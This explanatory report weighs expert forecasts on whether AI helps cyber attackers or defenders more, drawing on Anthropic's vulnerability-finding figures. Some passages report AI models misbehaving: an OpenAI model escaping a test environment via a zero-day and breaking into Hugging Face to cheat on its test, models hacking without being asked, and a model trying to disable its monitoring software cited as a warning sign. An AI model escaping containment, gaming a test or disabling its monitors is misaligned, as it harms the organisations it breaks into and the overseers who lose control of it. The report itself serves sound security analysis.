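Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real. Software maintainers can judge the reports much less favorably. The maintainers of Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published responses to 34 of Anthropic's reports, according to VulnCheck. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and were still assessing nine.

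These results can both be right, because the reports to curl came from a service that skips human review, and the security firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Severity ratings also need checking. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62% of them.

In October, Anthropic began offering unreviewed vulnerability reports to any eligible open-source project that asked for them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the company's own lack of reviewers as the bottleneck. Maintainers get reports sooner through the service, but they have to check the reports themselves. The service's page, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious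 flaws.

A fix also has to reach the people who use the software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it, but each device remains exposed until its manufacturer adopts the new version and the owner installs it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not devices have received it.

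### Which premises held up

The first-mover premise held for Glasswing's partners, because an American company had the model first and let them use it before the public could. Tang and colleagues had not discussed how much this would depend on a developer's decision to restrict access. The restriction also left out most defenders. By August, business customers could have a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, scan their code, but they received only the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

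The premise about data held best where the organization that found a flaw could also fix it. Companies using Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, with a model that was already on general sale. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. It did not say how many flaws they had found, so their repair rate can't be compared with the open-source figure. Still, authority over the code and people to work on it seem to have mattered more than private data about it.

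Tang and colleagues expected AI to write patches, and they listed "long-neglected open source software libraries" among the code that would benefit. But they did not consider who would check the reports, approve the fixes and get them installed. Neglected libraries have too few people to do this work. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, so making flaws easier to find can help attackers for as long as the backlog of fixes lasts.

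Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the fixes. In the longer run, it expects developers to catch most flaws before they release their software. Kelly and his co-authors have a much stronger case there, because a flaw caught before release does not need a volunteer to repair it or a customer to install an update.

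## How does Kelly's assessment compare with those of other experts?

Kelly and his co-authors expected AI to favor defenders in the near term and were unsure what would follow. Other experts have since agreed that defenders have a lot to gain, but several think attackers will benefit first.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took no position on whether AI favors attackers or defenders in his literature review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) thought that AI was helping defenders slightly but that this could reverse. Lennart Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, predicts that AI will help attackers first and defenders later. He argued this in the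 journal *International Security* and in a shorter essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *AI in Cyber Conflict*. The security writer Bruce Schneier reached a similar view in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

| Forecast | Near term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and co-authors, October 2024 | Defenders | Unsure, possibly "dismal" for poorly defended organizations |
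| Lohn's review, April 2025 | No single answer | No single answer |
| Withers, September 2025 | Defenders, slightly | Could turn toward attackers |
| Maschmeyer, 2026 | Attackers | Defenders |
| Schneier, April and May 2026 | Attackers | Defenders |

### Who gains more from better knowledge of a network?

Lohn asked how AI would change each argument for an attacker's or a defender's advantage. He considered several levels of AI ability, from error-prone assistants to systems better than any human expert, and came up with 44 likely effects that point in different directions. He also doubted that there is a single balance to measure. The balance could mean what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how much leverage a small country gains over a large one, and AI could reduce the damage while increasing the leverage. Lohn called his judgments preliminary. They came from structured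 brainstorming, so they are a good list of possibilities but provide little evidence of which effects are large.

One of Lohn's points counts against the home-field argument. AI can explain an unfamiliar system, such as the controls of a power plant, to an intruder. Lohn thought the system's owners would gain less because they probably understand it already. Suppose a security team understands 80% of its network and an intruder understands 20%. If AI brings both up to 90%, the intruder gains 70 percentage points, the team gains only 10, and the team no longer has a home-field advantage.

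Skilled intruders may not even start at a disadvantage to defenders. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once led the offensive hacking team at the National Security Agency (NSA). Joyce said his team put in the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. Owners knew what they had meant to install, he said, but "we know the technologies that are actually in use in that network."

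This objection is only partly fair to Kelly and his co-authors. They said that defenders had more data but acknowledged that many could not use it. A team that keeps records of everything but reads a tenth of them has much more to gain from AI than the team in the example. Lohn also noted that defenders often throw away potentially useful records because there are too many to handle. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of their data defenders were already using, which neither work measured.

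Lohn also argued that defenders have an advantage in the size of the models they can use. They can run the largest model they can afford on their own machines. An intruder inside the network must either use a small model or send data out to a larger one, and both options could expose the intruder. This advantage does not apply when attackers can study the code elsewhere, as they can with open-source software.

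Lohn was more hopeful than Kelly and his co-authors about small organizations. He thought that if AI with expert skills became widely available, a small company might become harder to break into than a large one because it has a smaller attack surface. But people commonly say that the best human attackers can eventually get into any target. Lohn inferred from this that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders, unless the defenders had already removed most of the flaws.

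### The cost of running the best models

Withers agreed with the 2024 report that AI's speed and scale were helping defenders. He gave more space to how attackers could gain the advantage, explaining that he did this because the consequences would be serious, not because the evidence was stronger. His evidence on phishing includes the survey by Kelly and his co-authors, so the two reports are not independent on that point.

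His objection about cost is the strongest one against the first-mover argument. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, but the best AI models are expensive to run and often do better when they run for longer. Suppose a thorough AI search for weaknesses costs $1,000 per system. A company with 10,000 systems would have to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search ten for $10,000 and would need to find only one way in. A defender who gets the best model first may still lose if they cannot afford to use it everywhere.

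The problem is smaller for widely used software, because the maker can search a product once and send the fix to every customer. The price of a given level of AI ability has also dropped at least tenfold each year, Withers estimates, although well-funded attackers can move on to newer models. Cost matters most for things that are unique to one organization, such as how it has connected its machines. That is also where Kelly and his co-authors thought defenders had their home-field advantage.

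### Which side do AI's mistakes hurt more?

Withers and Maschmeyer agree that AI is unreliable but disagree about who suffers from it. Withers thinks defenders do, because a defensive system that wrongly shuts down part of a network can stop a business from operating, while an attacker whose tool fails can often try again. Attackers who do not care about harming bystanders can tolerate even more mistakes.

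Maschmeyer thinks mistakes hurt attackers more than defenders, at least in government operations. A spy has to get into a particular network, stay hidden and steal the right information. An AI agent might break into the wrong company, alert the victim, or invent the data it was supposed to steal. In his view, AI is good at detecting patterns, which defense depends on, but bad at the creativity and deception that offense requires. AI could therefore make attacks more efficient without making them more effective.

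Maschmeyer's main example is an OpenAI model that escaped from a supposedly secure test environment through a zero-day it had found, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on the test. It took 17,600 actions within four days, or about three a minute, and Hugging Face caught it with the help of AI agents. Maschmeyer describes the detection as almost instant, but the model had still broken into a large corporate network, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants to steal something quickly.

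Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, says agents don't have to be so noisy. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) reports his claim that agents built by his new company, Armadin, can work at human speed to avoid triggering alarms and can evade a computer's security software in under an hour. Mandia was describing his own product, so his account needs independent testing. If he is right, an agent could slow down inside each network and still save time by attacking many networks at once.

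Maschmeyer's claim that AI is bad at deception is also too broad. In the experiment with 101 participants, AI-written phishing emails fooled as many people as emails written by experts, and Withers says experts generally consider such deception AI's biggest contribution to offense so far. Deceiving one person with one message is easier than staying hidden in a network for months. Withers is probably right about criminals who attack many victims and need only a few successes, while Maschmeyer's argument is stronger for espionage against a well-defended target.

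Maschmeyer also suggests using AI's weaknesses against attackers. Defenders could plant false information, waste an intruding agent's computing power on pointless tasks, or use prompt injection against the agent. Kelly and his co-authors treated prompt injection as a danger to defenders' own models, and Maschmeyer likewise tells defenders to test their agents against it.

### How long does a head start last?

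The first-mover argument depends on defenders having better AI than attackers for long enough to benefit from it. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* casts doubt on whether even Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public, gives defenders that lead. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, was about as capable. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

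Withers had identified a related uncertainty months before. He suggested giving powerful models first to the makers of critical software, much as Anthropic later did with Project Glasswing. How well this works depends partly on a question he left open, which is whether a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one can. If it does, defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix all the flaws that attackers with weaker models would find. If different models find different flaws, as human researchers do, attackers will still find some that the defenders missed.

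Defenders may also be unable to use the best models when they need them. According to Maschmeyer, Hugging Face tried to analyze its break-in with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards against hacking blocked the work, so the company had to use Chinese models that anyone can download. This is a strong point against the 2024 report, because a restriction meant to preserve defenders' advantage deprived a defender of it during an incident.

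Schneier's other main point is that finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing it. Lohn also identified installing patches as the slow step, and the low patch rates for the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects fit both accounts. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan divided systems by how easily their owners can patch them and confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Both are easy for phones, browsers and major internet services. Cars, electrical transformers and refrigerators often cannot get updates quickly, and real flaws in large cloud systems are hard to tell from false alarms.

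Schneier and Raghavan expected defense to win "eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. Schneier is optimistic about the long term because he expects AI to learn to write more secure software, which Kelly and his co-authors also predicted. Schneier and Raghavan would put machines that nobody can patch behind restrictive, constantly updated firewalls, which is close to what Kelly recommended for old industrial equipment in his 2024 podcast interview.

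### Do the 2026 warnings contradict the report?

Mandia gave his interview at the RSA Conference in March 2026 alongside Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command. They predicted two to three years of upheaval. Mandia called it "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two". Stamos said AI companies had already found thousands of bugs but lacked the capacity to check or fix them. He expected AI to produce sophisticated attack code on demand within perhaps six months to a year. He also expected teenagers to have the abilities of elite researchers once Chinese open models caught up. Mandia and Stamos both work for security companies, which benefit when customers are worried.

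Governments were more measured about whether attackers or defenders would win, but just as concerned about how little time there was to prepare. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI makes threats faster, larger and more sophisticated, although it will also improve defense "over time," according to the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agencies expected the hacking abilities of the most advanced models to become widely available within the year, despite companies' attempts to restrict them, but noted that the statement cites no classified evidence for this.

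In November, the US Government Accountability Office described gains for both attackers and defenders. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks, which is close to what Kelly and his co-authors had said two years earlier. In one case, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. The experts quoted in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) thought familiar security measures and policies could largely control the risks of language models. Those measures would have stopped the low-skilled attacker, but they don't help much against a zero-day.

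Whether any of this contradicts the 2024 report depends on what "near term" means, which Kelly and his co-authors never defined. The March interview was about 17 months after they published. If they meant a year or so, Mandia and Stamos were describing the later period that the report left open. But Kelly said "short- to mid-term", and 2026 and 2027 would normally count as mid-term for a forecast made in 2024.

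The timelines can still be compatible. Defenders could have been slightly ahead until late 2025, as Withers thought, before attackers took a lead that will last a few years. The reasoning is harder to reconcile. Maschmeyer expects attackers to gain first because defenders are slow to adopt new tools, with small and medium-sized companies the easiest targets. Schneier points to the many systems that never get patched. Kelly and his co-authors knew about both problems in 2024 but treated them mainly as a danger to organizations that fell behind. If most organizations fall behind, attackers can have the advantage overall even while a few large companies become much safer.

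### Kelly's statements in 2026

Kelly commented on the Trump administration's new cyber strategy in March, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Experts Weigh in on the 2026 Cyber Strategy* (2026). He welcomed its emphasis on protecting American innovation and said that AI and quantum computing could be "engines of strategic surprise". He said the United States and its allies had to stay at the leading edge so that surprise would work in their favor. This resembles the first-mover argument but concerns competition between countries, and a country could lead in AI while its hospitals and water utilities remained easy to hack.

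Kelly's next statement, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), was about AI loss of control. Mark Beall runs the AI Policy Network, and Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The three described a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in late April, where they spoke at two conferences and met researchers, officials and people from industry. They wrote that neither country could manage the risk alone and that cooperating was "not a concession". They also said they had found a basis for structured dialogue.

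Kelly contributed a method developed at IST that adapts what intelligence agencies call indications and warning. Analysts decide in advance which events would probably come before a crisis, such as troops gathering before an invasion, and then watch for them. For AI, one such sign might be a model that tries to disable the software monitoring it. The article describes the method in a single sentence and does not list IST's own warning signs, so readers cannot judge from it how well the method works.

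Neither statement discusses how AI affects hacking. They show that Kelly was working on other risks in the first half of 2026, but not whether he still thought AI favored defenders.

### Kelly's colleagues at IST

IST takes no institutional positions, so its staff speak for themselves. Several have focused on the organizations of greatest concern in the 2024 report, those without the money or expertise to protect themselves. In the comments on the March strategy, Michael Klein pointed out that schools and local governments had lost federal cybersecurity support. A federal pilot program for school cybersecurity had received requests for $3.7 billion but had a budget of $200 million. Joshua Corman was most worried about water and hospitals.

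Nicholas Leiserson, who heads IST's Center for Advancing Cybersecurity, was more alarmed by December. He testified on December 2 at *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), a joint hearing of two House Oversight subcommittees. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), he illustrated the problems with three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage, and asked Congress to help Americans "weather the coming storm".

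By then, hacking and loss of control had become difficult to separate. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had carried out a series of hacks in the previous six months. In many of them, no one had asked the AI to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another witness, still blamed human decisions, because people had designed the test environments, supplied the passwords and supervised the runs. The usual comparison of attackers and defenders fits these cases poorly, since the company whose model did the damage may have been testing the model's safety.

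White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Leiserson told the subcommittees the government "needs to stand in" for organizations that lack the resources to respond to attacks. In 2024, Kelly put more emphasis on private innovation and on choosing a capable security provider. The two positions are compatible because a government can pay for a private service, but an underfunded water utility would need outside funding to follow Kelly's advice.

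At the same hearing, Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks made an argument much closer to Kelly's. He said there was too much data, moving too fast, for people to handle alone, and that security teams needed AI to detect and stop attacks. But he said too few organizations had adopted it.

Leiserson also wanted the government to put into effect a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Without it, he said, officials would see what was happening to private companies only through a "soda straw". The reports could also help settle the disagreement among the forecasters, who have had little systematic evidence of how often attacks succeed.
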